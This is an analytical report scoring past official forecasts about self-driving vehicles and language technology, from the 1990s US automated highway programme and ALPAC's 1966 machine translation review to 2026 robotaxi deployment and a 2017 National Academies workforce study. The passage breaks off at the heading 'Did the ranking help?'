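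In 1994 the department gave the work to a consortium of nine organisations, including General Motors, Carnegie Mellon University and California's transport department, and planned to contribute about $20 million a year. The consortium had three years to stage a demonstration and seven to choose a preferred design for the whole country.

The possible designs differed in how much they relied on roadway equipment. In the simplest, each car would carry its own sensors and computers and drive in ordinary traffic on unmodified roads. In the most elaborate, equipment in fenced-off lanes would help control the cars, which would communicate with each other and travel close together in platoons.

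Most of the expected benefit came from the special lanes. The consortium assumed that an ordinary lane carries 2,200 vehicles an hour. In its computer models, a lane of platoons carried between 2,300 and 11,000, but there was little gain when automated cars mixed with human drivers. Automated roads therefore looked much better than automated cars to a government that wanted to relieve congestion. But somebody had to build the lanes before anyone owned a car that could use them, and state and local officials worried about the cost and the politics of lanes closed to ordinary drivers.

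The demonstration took place on schedule in August 1997, on 7.6 miles of carpool lane behind concrete barriers near San Diego. Eight Buicks drove in single file, following magnets in the road. Carnegie Mellon and Houston's transit authority showed buses and cars that relied on their own sensors. Four months later the department said it would stop funding the consortium. The department now preferred technologies that carmakers could introduce sooner, such as collision warnings, and its research money had run short when the 1991 law expired.

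The programme could meet its deadline and still lead to no deployment because Congress had required only a demonstration on a test track. This was an easy test, since prepared cars on a closed lane avoid most of the difficulties of driving. The Transportation Research Board committee wrote that the consortium had designed the demonstration more to display the technology than to assess it. Preparing it had also taken attention away from practical questions, such as who would be liable for a crash.

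The committee agreed with the decision to end the programme. It thought seven years was too short to settle on a national design, and it objected that the consortium had to both promote automated highways and judge whether they would work. For example, the consortium reported that experts at a two-day workshop expected minimal effects on land use, but the committee found no such conclusion in the workshop's draft report.

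Government Technology, a magazine for public officials, gave the programme's longer-term goal as automated highways in public use by 2020. It credited the goal to the 1991 law, but the relevant passage of the law mentions only 1997. The United States had no such highways in 2020. Americans instead got cars that drove in mixed traffic using their own sensors, the design that had looked least useful. Early studies for the department had called magnetic markers or overhead wires the most promising way to steer, and had suggested commuters and express buses as the first users. The first users were instead taxi passengers, whose cars steered without magnets or wires.

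The committee's own cautious judgement has held up better. Its members disagreed about whether fully automated vehicles would ever do much to improve safety or reduce congestion. They agreed only that any such improvement would take time, and gave no date.

### Britain's aim for 2021

The November 2017 budget of the British finance minister, Philip Hammond, set out the aim of "fully self-driving cars, without a human operator, on UK roads by 2021", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Budget 2017* (2017). In a television interview covered by Road Safety GB's *Government confirms driverless cars to be tested on UK roads in 2018* (2017), Hammond also spoke of having such cars in use by then.

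The phrase "on UK roads" could mean anything from one test car to a million taxis. RAND's *Driverless Cars* (2017) took the narrower view that the reforms could allow companies to test cars by 2021 without a human operator inside or outside the vehicle. Neither version had come true by the end of 2021. The British public couldn't hail or buy a driverless car, and the official code of practice for trials still required a safety operator who could take control from inside or outside the car.

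Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, and ministers then expected it to be fully in force in the second half of 2027. In late October 2026, Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was still preparing to bring its service to London (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

Yet the cars Hammond described existed before his deadline. In October 2020, Waymo began offering the public rides with nobody in the driver's seat in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. The British aim was therefore about right on what the cars could do, but several years early on their deployment. The Conversation (2017) doubted that British projects would have much impact, because there was no public evidence that Britain was ahead of its rivals.

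The government also estimated, according to *UK budget aims for driverless cars by 2021* (2017), that the British driverless car industry would be worth £28 billion by 2035, which is still nine years away.

### Japan's roadmaps

Japan used more precise terms, taken from an engineering scale of driving automation. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3, the driver can look away in certain conditions but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car drives without human help within a defined area or set of conditions.

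Japan's Cabinet Office aimed to have Level 2 systems on the market by 2017, Level 3 by 2020 and Level 4 by 2025. The government published a national roadmap in 2014 and then revised it every year because, the Cabinet Office explained, the field was moving so fast. Frequent revision is sensible for planning, but it makes the forecasts hard to score, because officials can move a date before they miss it. An early Cabinet Office schedule put a Level 3 function in the "early 2020s", which is much easier to meet than 2020. The economy ministry's *Panel on Business Strategies for Automated Driving* also cautioned that the timing of Level 3 and above needed further discussion and appeared only for reference.

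The prime minister, Shinzo Abe, was less careful. SIP-adus, the government's research programme on automated driving, later quoted a March 2018 speech in which he said that by the 2020 Tokyo Olympics "we will realize an automated driving society". The pandemic delayed the Games by a year. Toyota ran self-driving shuttle buses in the athletes' village, with staff on board, and suspended them for several days after one hit a visually impaired judo competitor.

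Japan only just met its Level 3 target. Honda obtained approval for a Level 3 car in November 2020, which SIP-adus describes as a world first. Honda leased out 100 of the cars, starting in March 2021, and they could drive themselves only in slow traffic on expressways.

Japan's government also wanted Level 4 passenger services in limited regions by 2020, according to the 2019 SIP-adus plan. The first opened in the town of Eiheiji in May 2023. Its small electric carts travel at about 12 kilometres an hour along a former railway line and follow a buried wire, which arguably makes the service closer to the American automated highway than to a robotaxi.

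The roadmap set 2025 as the date for Level 4 systems for expressways to be on the market and for their wider use in freight, according to JAMA, the Japanese carmakers' association. By the end of that year, no carmaker was selling a Level 4 car to the Japanese public, and freight companies were still running their automated trucks with drivers aboard. The government has since set a goal of driverless transport services in more than 100 places in fiscal 2027, according to MarkLines' *Commercial Vehicle Level 4 Automated Driving*. Báo Nghệ An's *Japan aims for 10,000 level 4 self-driving cars by 2030* describes a proposal for 10,000 Level 4 vehicles by the end of the decade.

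### The White House and three million drivers

Britain and Japan set dates for self-driving vehicles. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (December 2016) estimated how the vehicles might affect jobs. It was a follow-up to the October report on AI that contained the "very unlikely" forecast, and officials wrote both. emptywheel's blog post *The Future of Work Part 2* (2016) lists the Council of Economic Advisers among the December report's writers and complains of "weak wording and plenty of caveats".

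The council multiplied the number of people in each driving occupation in May 2015 by the share of those jobs that it thought automated vehicles could threaten or substantially change. The share was lower where driving is only part of the work, as it is for school bus drivers, who also look after children.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2015 | Share at risk | Jobs at risk (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,678,280 | 80–100% | 1.34–1.68 |
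| Light truck and delivery drivers | 826,510 | 20–60% | 0.17–0.50 |
| School and special bus drivers | 505,560 | 30–40% | 0.15–0.20 |
| Self-employed drivers | 364,000 | 90–100% | 0.33–0.36 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 180,960 | 60–100% | 0.11–0.18 |
| City and intercity bus drivers | 168,620 | 60–100% | 0.10–0.17 |
| Total | 3,723,930 | 59–83% | 2.20–3.09 |

This estimate of exposure covers the jobs that self-driving vehicles could affect if they became good enough and people adopted them. The council didn't subtract new jobs, and it warned that the changes could take years or decades. The rest of the report was just as guarded. In a passage quoted by International Business Times, the council wrote that AI might "not have large, new effects on the economy".

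Others repeated the number with much less caution. The Journalist's Resource, which summarises research for reporters, wrote that self-driving vehicles "will" replace 2 to 3 million American drivers over the next 15 years. This is an impact forecast with a deadline of about 2031, but the council hadn't made it.

Heavy truck drivers hold more than half of the jobs at risk, so the estimate depends mostly on trucks. In 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2 million heavy truck drivers, roughly a fifth more than in 2015. Driverless vehicles entered the taxi trade first, but taxi drivers make up only about 5% of the total.

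### Driverless vehicles in 2026

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Hong reports that it operated in 15 American cities at the end of October 2026, with 15 more to follow. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the 2024 total, and by February 2026 it was giving over 400,000 a week.

The number of rides has probably grown since then, but nobody outside the company knows by how much. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) raised the possibility that the monthly total was more than twice the February rate. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reported in October that the company had 4,000 cars. With that fleet, four million rides a month would mean about 33 rides per car per day, which seems high.

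Robotaxi services open to the public in stages, which complicates any count of the cities they serve. Waymo began letting the public ride in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) described a gradual opening after tens of thousands of people had signed up. In mid-October, *From the road* (Waymo, 2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a car.

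China also has large robotaxi services. By late 2025 the technology company Baidu was giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week. Self-driving trucks are further behind. In spring 2025 the American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request.

The engineering is impressive, but these cars are still a tiny part of transport. The United States has more than 280 million registered vehicles, about 70,000 for every Waymo. Waymo aims to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to Dimauro. Even if each did the work of three full-time drivers, they would replace 60,000 people, a small fraction of 2 to 3 million.

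Self-driving vehicles may still hurt drivers in particular cities. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. This before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the decline Waymo caused, because the number of drivers and the demand for rides also change. But the decline is the sort of effect the White House officials had in mind, on a much smaller scale.

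### Late or wrong?

It seems fairer to call a forecast "late" if people eventually got what officials described, or are now getting it. "Wrong" is the better word if they got something else, or if the claim was far from true and still is.

| Target or estimate | Due | What happened | Main error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: automated road or test track | 1997 | Demonstration in August 1997 | None | Met |
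| US: one preferred national design | 2002 | Government ended funding in 1997 | Deployment | Wrong |
| US: automated highways in public use | 2020 | None; driverless taxis on ordinary roads instead | Deployment | Wrong |
| Japan: Level 3 technology | 2020 | Approval in 2020, then 100 cars | None | Met |
| Japan: Level 4 services in limited regions | 2020 | First service in 2023 | Deployment | Late |
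| Japan: "automated driving society" | 2020 | Shuttles with staff aboard in 2021 | Deployment | Wrong |
| Britain: cars without a human operator | 2021 | Law in 2024; Waymo still preparing for London in October 2026 | Deployment | Late |
| Japan: Level 4 on expressways | 2025 | No cars on sale to the public | Deployment | Late |
| US: 2.2–3.1 million driving jobs at risk | No date | More truck drivers in 2023 than in 2015 | Too early to say | Open |

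The target of one national design needs a caveat because the government cancelled the work meant to meet it, though the academy committee doubted that the consortium could have succeeded even with steady funding. A stricter scorer could also count Japan's expressway target as a failure of capability, since no company had shown that a private car could handle Japanese expressways without a driver's help.

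### Why the dates slipped

Officials in 2017 could have found most of the obstacles in the Transportation Research Board committee's 1998 review. The committee wrote that deployment of self-contained automated cars would depend on when the technology became "affordable, effective, and safe", and warned that liability was unsettled.

A car can handle nearly every mile of a route and still not be ready, because the remaining situations are rare and sometimes dangerous. In October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Few test programmes would have included that sequence of events. California suspended Cruise's permits, and in December 2024 General Motors, which had first tested automated cars in the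 1950s, stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

Rarity also makes safety slow to prove. American traffic kills about 1.2 people for every 100 million miles driven. If a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous, the chance of its covering n miles without a death would be

P = e^(−rn), where r = 1.2 ÷ 100,000,000

This chance falls to 5% when n reaches about 250 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than eleven years to cover that distance. Companies can learn faster from minor crashes and simulations, but those are less direct evidence about deaths. It is also unclear how much the old miles still count after a big change to the software. People planning Japan's move from Level 3 to Level 4 expected to need experiments to show the public that the vehicles were safe, according to CarSifu's *Japan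 steps up self-driving to revive rural areas, help elderly*.

Waymo also has to pay to buy, equip, charge, clean and park every car it adds. It raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October, partly to fund expansion. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. The division has other businesses, so these figures don't show Waymo's own loss, but they suggest that replacing the driver has not yet made taxis cheap to run.

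Law mattered more in some countries than in others. In the United States, Congress had not passed a national law on driverless vehicles by the end of 2025, and the states set most of the rules. Waymo could therefore start in Arizona, which welcomed it, while California required separate permits for driving and for carrying passengers. Chinese companies likewise began in cities whose governments wanted them. Companies in Britain had no similar local option and had to wait for Parliament to legislate.

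Parliament also had to decide who is responsible for a crash. Takashi Oguchi, a traffic engineer at Tokyo University, told CarSifu that "no one has figured out an answer". The British law of 2024 makes the company behind the system responsible for how the car drives itself. But legal permission doesn't create a market, as Japan changed its traffic laws in time for Level 3 in 2020 and Honda still leased out only 100 cars.

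## How accurate were official judgements of language technology?

Officials expected self-driving vehicles too early, but the best-known official judgements of language technology were pessimistic and held up for at least ten years. However, the agencies that paid for the research read those judgements and cut its funding, and the cuts may have helped make the predictions come true.

### A committee on translating Russian

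In the 1950s American agencies began paying for research on machine translation, mostly because they wanted to read Soviet science. In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation, also acting for the Department of Defense and the CIA, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up ALPAC, which first met in April 1964 and published its report in November 1966.

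The request covered the whole field of machine translation, but as Hutchins (1996) points out in *ALPAC*, the committee looked only at the US government's needs, mainly translation from Russian. It also decided that the agencies had funded the research for practical reasons, so it judged the research by its practical results.

ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, came from Bell Telephone Laboratories. The other members were a psychologist, a computer scientist, two linguists (one of whom left early) and two former machine translation researchers, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger. Several people who were still building translation systems gave evidence, but none sat on the committee. ALPAC therefore had no members with grants to defend, though Hays and Oettinger were hardly neutral either, since they had become disillusioned with the field.

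ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) begins by reporting a surplus of human translators. One federal service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. The government spent roughly $13 million a year on translation, and over ten years it had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related research, though Hutchins puts the American research on machine translation alone nearer $12–13 million. ALPAC was puzzled that anyone would pay to mechanise "a small and already economically depressed industry". It also noted that a scientist could learn to read Russian papers in his own field in 200 hours or less.

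### Onions, bows and maritime piglets

ALPAC defined machine translation as going from source text to useful translated text without human help. To show how far away this was, it printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One version called guinea pigs "maritime piglets". Another listed alternatives for ambiguous words, so the Russian word *luk*, which means both onion and bow, appeared as "onion/bow" among the seeds in an experiment.

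Besides funny examples, the committee had better evidence from an experiment by its psychologist, John Carroll. He took three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book, and recruited 18 Harvard students who knew no Russian and 18 people who read scientific Russian well. Each rated 144 sentences from 1 (hopelessly unintelligible) to 9 (perfectly clear), without knowing which ones a machine had translated and without seeing two versions of the same sentence. Then they read the original, or a careful translation of it, and rated how much it added to what they had understood, with a higher rating indicating a less faithful translation.

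The students gave the three human translations average clarity scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the three machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. Their faithfulness ratings ranked the translations in almost the same order. Some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human ones, but every machine translation scored well below every human one overall. In a separate study, people reading unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations and scored 29% lower on comprehension.

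ALPAC then worked out when unedited machine output would save money:

S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

Here S is the saving per 1,000 words, C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is a reader's hourly cost to the employer, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours it takes to read 1,000 words of each. With ALPAC's figures, this becomes

S = 21.60 − 7.63 − 10 × N × (0.16 − 0.08) = 13.97 − 0.80N

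so the machine saved money only for documents with 17 readers or fewer. Cheaper computers wouldn't have changed this much. If machine translation had been free, human translation would still have been the better buy for anything with more than 27 readers, because bad prose wasted so much of their time.

The weak point in ALPAC's calculation is N, the number of readers per translation. One agency made 175 copies of most translations, and ALPAC counted each copy as a reader, although elsewhere it worried about translations that nobody reads.

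The committee also compared the yearly cost of translating 11 million Russian words by different methods:

| Method | Quality, according to ALPAC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Translators on the government's staff | Good | $440,000 |
| Contract translators | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| The federal translation service | Fair | $240,000 |
| Machine, unedited | Unsatisfactory | Over $80,000 |
| Machine, with human editing | Fair | $400,000 |
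| Human translators with computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |

Hutchins writes in *Machine Translation over Fifty Years* that ALPAC found machine translation twice as expensive as human translation. The figures in the table are less unfavourable to machine translation, since edited machine output cost more than contract translation but less than work by staff translators. The favourable figure in the last row was partly a guess, because ALPAC assumed that glossaries would halve spending on translators' pay. It also left out the cost of the computers.

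### Diagnosis, forecast and advice

ALPAC was right about the quality of machine translation, but its judgement of its usefulness was less certain. Troike (1976) reports in *The Future of MT* that scientists at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory and at Euratom, the European atomic energy body, chose machine translation when human translation was also available. They may have valued speed, and experts can often guess what a garbled sentence about their own subject means. ALPAC was also right that the US government had plenty of translators, but in Canada the policy of governing in two languages soon created more work than translators could handle.

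Hutchins agrees that ALPAC had good reason to be sceptical, but criticises it for ignoring the needs of business and of other countries. ALPAC also printed sentences from a 1954 demonstration by IBM and Georgetown University beside the four samples of 1960s output, and remarked that the older sentences were more readable. Hutchins calls this comparison perhaps a major flaw. The demonstrators had chosen 49 sentences in advance and built a system with 250 words and six grammar rules to translate them. The later systems had to translate an ordinary scientific article, and two of the four were still prototypes.

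The comparison is worthless as evidence that the field had gone backwards. But ALPAC also used it to warn that early results on selected text had been "deceptively encouraging", which seems a fair lesson to draw from a rehearsed demonstration.

ALPAC wrote that "there is no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It gave no date, but thought a sudden or quick success "very unlikely". Ten years later this still looked right. Locke (1975) wrote in *Machine Translation* that computers still could not predict meaning. A Canadian system called Météo began translating weather forecasts in 1976, but these use few words and simple grammar. Twenty years on, companies were selling general systems, but users mostly had to edit the output or restrict the wording of the source text. The forecast was therefore correct over both periods on ALPAC's definition of "useful", but if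 the word includes rough text that a specialist can follow, the forecast was already wrong when ALPAC made it.

ALPAC left open the possibility that machine translation would eventually work. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led the research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, though he thought nobody could predict when. In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in the field, had gone further than ALPAC, arguing that fully automatic translation of high quality was impossible in principle. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen". A translator knows that "pen" here means an enclosure for children or animals, because boxes don't fit into writing pens. Bar-Hillel thought no program could work this out without a vast encyclopedia. Large language models have learned enough of this kind of knowledge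 from text to interpret the sentence correctly, so his argument has held up less well than ALPAC's caution about timing.

ALPAC advised the government to fund computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science. It also recommended practical work on making human translation faster, cheaper and easier to evaluate. In a 1996 article, Hutchins lists only the practical proposals and concludes that ALPAC's recommendations supported no research on language processing. This is unfair, since computational linguistics comes first on the committee's list.

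ALPAC's practical advice on computer aids for translators was good. It had looked at a small trial by German military translators, who took 66% longer on average without computer-made glossaries and made a third fewer errors with them. By the 1990s many translators were using software that looked up terms and retrieved earlier translations of similar sentences.

Pierce later asked for $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, enough for four or five large centres. He wrote that small experiments had been deceptive and that researchers could tackle the real problems "only above a certain scale" of grammar, dictionary and text. He was right that scale mattered, although he was thinking of grammars written by linguists, which isn't how the problem was eventually solved.

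### Did ALPAC cause the stagnation?

ALPAC's forecast may have affected the outcome it predicted. Before publication, some reviewers feared that the report, read alone, would end support for computational linguistics as well as machine translation, so the academy added Pierce's request for funds.

American machine translation was already shrinking by then. The projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, Georgetown's received no money after 1963, Harvard's stopped in 1964 and MIT's in 1965. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to about $0.6 million in 1962 and 1963, but jumped to $2 million in 1964, when the Air Force's own translation system became fully operational. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that "the bloom is now off the rose" and counted only a small number of American institutions with projects.

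Some work on machine translation continued after ALPAC's 1966 report. Wayne State University carried on until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. The Air Force kept using machine translation and replaced its system with a newer one, Systran, in 1970. Still, Hutchins and Troike agree that the report virtually ended US government support for the research.

Governments in other countries kept funding machine translation, so their projects are a rough test of what would have happened without the report. A group at Grenoble University spent the 1960s on a system for translating Russian mathematics and physics into French, found the results disappointing, and built a second system that never went into regular use. The European Communities' large Eurotra project ended with no working system in prospect. Systran and Météo did find users, but neither produced reliable, unedited translations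 of general text. If a lack of American money had been the main obstacle, these groups should have got further.

The ALPAC report probably did more to move research abroad than to delay good machine translation. Even Troike, who was asking for a new American research effort and so had reason to blame ALPAC, called the funding cut "timely" because the existing programs had used up what the computers and linguistics of the day could offer.

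A better-funded American field might have come across statistical methods sooner. In the late 1980s a group at IBM took the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French, and calculated how likely each word in one language was to correspond to particular words in the other, using virtually no linguistic rules. Nearly half of their translated phrases matched the official version or were acceptable alternatives, which surprised most researchers. But the method needed cheap computing and large amounts of electronic text, and researchers had neither in 1966. The IBM group took its inspiration from speech recognition, a field about which another official panel had been much more hopeful.

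### Speech recognition by numbers

In 1971 a study group under the computer scientist Allen Newell advised the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, on whether computers could learn to understand connected speech. The group proposed a five-year programme with numerical targets. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy compares these targets with the results of Harpy, a system he helped build at Carnegie-Mellon University.

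| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Sentences misunderstood | Under 10% | 5% |
| Computing per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | About a tenth of that |
| Time allowed | Five years | Met |

Reddy calls this one of the few five-year predictions in AI that came true on time and within budget. He is not neutral, but anyone can check the arithmetic, whereas what ALPAC meant by "useful" is still debatable.

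The targets were easier to meet than they look, because they allowed a system to work on one narrow task, in this case finding documents, and to assume that speakers would use only certain kinds of sentence. The group did not specify how narrow the task and grammar could be. Carnegie-Mellon's other main system, Hearsay-II, misunderstood 16% of sentences when it used the same simple grammar as Harpy and 26% when it used a more complex one. Harpy also did best when engineers tuned it to each speaker. On strings of digits, its word error rate rose from 2% to 7% without that tuning, and to as much as 11% over a noisy telephone line.

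A funded target also helps bring about the result it describes, so this success needs the same caveat as ALPAC's pessimism. The targets didn't mention the statistical methods that turned out to matter most. Dragon, an earlier Carnegie-Mellon system, treated speech as a chain of hidden states and searched for the most probable path through them. It was slow but more accurate than the system before it, and methods like this later dominated speech recognition and then influenced translation.

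### Lighthill's two months

Britain's Science Research Council, a public funding body, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, whether AI research deserved its money. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and described the resulting *Lighthill Report* (1973) as "a highly personal view". He approved of practical automation and computer models of the brain, but doubted the value of the general research on robots and language that was meant to connect the two.

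In his 1973 report on artificial intelligence, James Lighthill called machine translation the field's most notorious disappointment and cited ALPAC's 1966 review as his evidence. His report therefore does not independently confirm ALPAC's judgement.

Several of his claims are specific enough to score:

- Research so far "augur[ed] badly" for translation programs versatile enough to be commercially valuable. This held for about two decades. Firms did buy translation systems from the 1970s, but they had to edit the output or control the input.
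- Money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". Harpy's thousand words three years later were not ordinary speech, but the methods behind such systems led there eventually, so this was wrong.
- Machine reading of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach". By the late 1990s banks and post offices were using machines to read handwritten cheques and addresses.
- The 1970s were the wrong decade to start building computer tutors that teach in natural language. This was right, and unusually for Lighthill it had a date.

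Lighthill argued mainly that language programs succeeded only when they contained detailed knowledge of their subject. He concluded that a general language program was unlikely, since people would have to supply that knowledge for one subject after another. He was right that the knowledge was necessary, but he didn't foresee that a program might acquire it by training on enormous amounts of text.

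Lighthill was nevertheless a better forecaster than some of the researchers who wrote to him. They raised the possibility of an all-purpose machine intelligence in the 1980s and of machines more intelligent than people by 2000. He sensibly advised comparing such predictions with the field's past ones.

The council printed replies alongside the report. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland argued that the middle category Lighthill disliked was basic research with aims of its own. Christopher Longuet-Higgins thought AI was valuable mainly for what it could teach psychologists, and Donald Michie, who led much of the work at Edinburgh, defended AI as a subject in its own right. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, was more sympathetic to Lighthill and disliked the label "artificial intelligence". ALPAC's unanimous text had given readers no such objections, but publishing them didn't soften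 the effect of Lighthill's report much. An introduction to the report's online edition describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted for almost a decade.

### Just before ChatGPT

By the late 2010s official inquiries were studying AI as a whole, and language was only a small part. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* Its members concentrated on "narrow" AI, systems that each do a particular task, because they saw progress there. They urged the government to investigate how people might use AI to mislead the public. They did not forecast that a single program would soon write essays, translate and answer questions on almost anything. Such programs make the distinction between narrow and general AI much harder to apply.

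The peers had little evidence to draw on. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017, but OpenAI did not release its first GPT model until two months after the committee reported.

Congress created the US National Security Commission on AI in 2018. Its 15 members, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, delivered their final report in March 2021, about nine months after OpenAI gave selected users access to GPT-3, which could write passable articles. The commission correctly warned that AI could produce original text for disinformation campaigns. But it treated machine-written text mainly as a weapon for foreign adversaries, and did not predict that a chatbot would become an everyday tool for students and office workers, as ChatGPT did after its release 20 months later.

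Language models were among the most important developments in AI over the following five years. The Lords' report did not mention them, and the American report mentioned them but did not forecast their development. Congress had asked the American commission about national security, which partly excuses the gap in its report.

### Machine translation now

Useful machine translation, which ALPAC did not foresee, now exists. Since 2006 researchers have compared systems each year at a public evaluation called WMT. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, which covered 60 systems. For news, speech and social media, the organisers chose texts they expected to be difficult. Professional annotators marked the errors in translations for 15 language pairs.

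Human translations finished in the top group, whose members the judges could not reliably separate, for only 6 of the 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, did best overall and led the other systems in 14 pairs. Each human translation was one translator's attempt, and a better translator might have won more often. Similarly, Carroll found in the 1960s that even a carefully published human translation fell short of full marks. His best machine translation scored far below the worst human one, but that gap has now closed or reversed for most of the languages tested. Companies have released stronger models since these tests.

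ALPAC thought machines were probably unsuitable for literary translation. In the 2025 test, literary texts were the easiest to translate and transcribed speech was the hardest, probably because the automatic transcripts contained mistakes. The English literary text was an amateur story from a fan fiction website, so the result is weak evidence about poetry. Kocmi and colleagues also report that the best systems still have difficulty with unusual spelling and grammar, specialist terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender.

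The first item on ALPAC's list of practical work was better methods for evaluating translations, which researchers still need. Automatic scoring programs ranked one system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, first in all but one language pair, but human judges ranked it considerably lower.

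## How does the 2017 US study of information technology and work score today?

In April 2017, two months before Google researchers published the transformer, an American academy committee forecast how computers would affect work over the next ten years. The committee described much of what large language models can do today. But it rated the boldest parts of that description as less likely, and it expected self-driving vehicles to spread and reduce the need for drivers.

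Chapter 2 of the National Academies' *Information Technology and the U.S. Workforce* (2017) lists six developments that were "likely over the coming decade" and three that were less likely but would have major effects. Few official panels rank their forecasts or give them a common time frame, so this list is unusually easy to score. The decade ends in 2027, so the scores are provisional, though a technology that people already use is unlikely to disappear by then.

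### Scoring the nine developments

The scoring rules below were written with knowledge of what happened after 2017, so they follow the plain meaning of the committee's words, with one exception. The committee thought self-driving cars were already in limited commercial use and gave Tesla's "self-driving mode" as an example, but a driver had to supervise that software. If supervised driving counted, the forecast would have come true almost at once, so the rule requires a car with no human driver.

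| Development | Committee's wording | Resolution rule | Evidence by late 2026 | Provisional verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robots (likely) | Self-driving vehicles "will mature and become more widespread" | The public can ride without a human driver in several US cities | Waymo operates in 15 | Met |
| Assembly-line automation (likely) | "Further technical progress", with a spread to lower-volume manufacturing | Robots become common in small-batch production as well as in large plants | Factories install over twice as many robots a year as in 2014, but people still sew most clothes | Partly met |
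| Machine perception (likely) | Competence in speech and vision "will advance" | Machines match people on ordinary speech and photographs outside the laboratory | Phones transcribe speech, and driverless cars recognise pedestrians | Met |
| Translation (likely) | "Might advance" to reliable and widespread "real-time translating telephones" | Ordinary phones translate calls live, and callers can rely on the result | Apple and Google have offered this since 2025, but reliability varies by language | Partly met |
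| Text reading (likely) | The gap between computers and people "is likely to narrow" | Machines come clearly closer to people at extracting information from documents | Language models summarise long documents and answer questions about them | Met |
| Work-flow automation (likely) | Computers "automate or semi-automate routine work flows" | Offices commonly use trained software for scheduling, letters and records | Many firms use language models for all three | Met |
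| Privacy-preserving learning (less likely) | Would "dramatically increase the variety" of applications on the market | Medical and other products appear that privacy concerns had blocked | Methods exist, but they cost a lot of quality | Not met |
| Teaching by instruction (less likely) | Computers learn tasks "through instruction from their users" | People who can't program get working software by describing it | Language models write and run programs on request | Met |
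| Human-level reading (less likely) | "Human-level reading by computers" | A model answers questions about unfamiliar documents as well as an educated adult | Models outscore most people in professional exams | Met |

Assembly lines are a doubtful case. The committee reported that annual sales of industrial robots had reached 230,000 by 2014. Factories installed about 540,000 in 2024, more than half of them in China. But the committee thought robots able to handle soft materials could bring a little clothing and leather production back to richer countries. Adidas tried something similar with highly automated shoe factories in Germany and Atlanta, but closed both by 2020 and moved some of the methods to suppliers in Asia.

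The forecast about work-flow automation came true, but not through the products the committee cited. The committee named two start-ups that scheduled meetings, Claralabs and x.ai, and IBM's Watson, a question-answering system that IBM was applying to medicine. In 2021 x.ai closed, and in 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business. Offices later got the same functions from language models. Japan's experts had made a similar mistake when they expected a worldwide network based on ISDN.

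The committee used "privacy-preserving learning" to mean methods that train on people's data while guaranteeing that nobody can recover facts about an individual. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model it had trained with a mathematical guarantee of this kind. Google reported that it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. This is progress, but it hasn't produced the large number of medical applications the committee imagined.

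The two "less likely" developments that did arrive fall somewhat short of the committee's description, though hardly by enough to change the verdict. The committee wrote that teaching computers by instruction would raise the number of effective programmers from a short supply to "billions of people", which hasn't happened. It also wrote that a computer with human-level reading would be better read than any person "by a factor of millions". A person who reads 250 words a minute for an hour a day reads about 330 million words in sixty years. Meta trained its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on roughly 11 trillion words, about 33,000 times as many.

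The table leaves out effects on jobs because the committee seldom made definite predictions about them. It said that self-driving vehicles would have "possibly significant impacts", that better perception "could augment or replace" security guards, and that work-flow automation "may reduce" the need for clerical staff. By Sherman Kent's standard, none of these phrases gives a probability. A reader in the labour department would have wanted to know mostly about these effects.

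### Did the ranking help?

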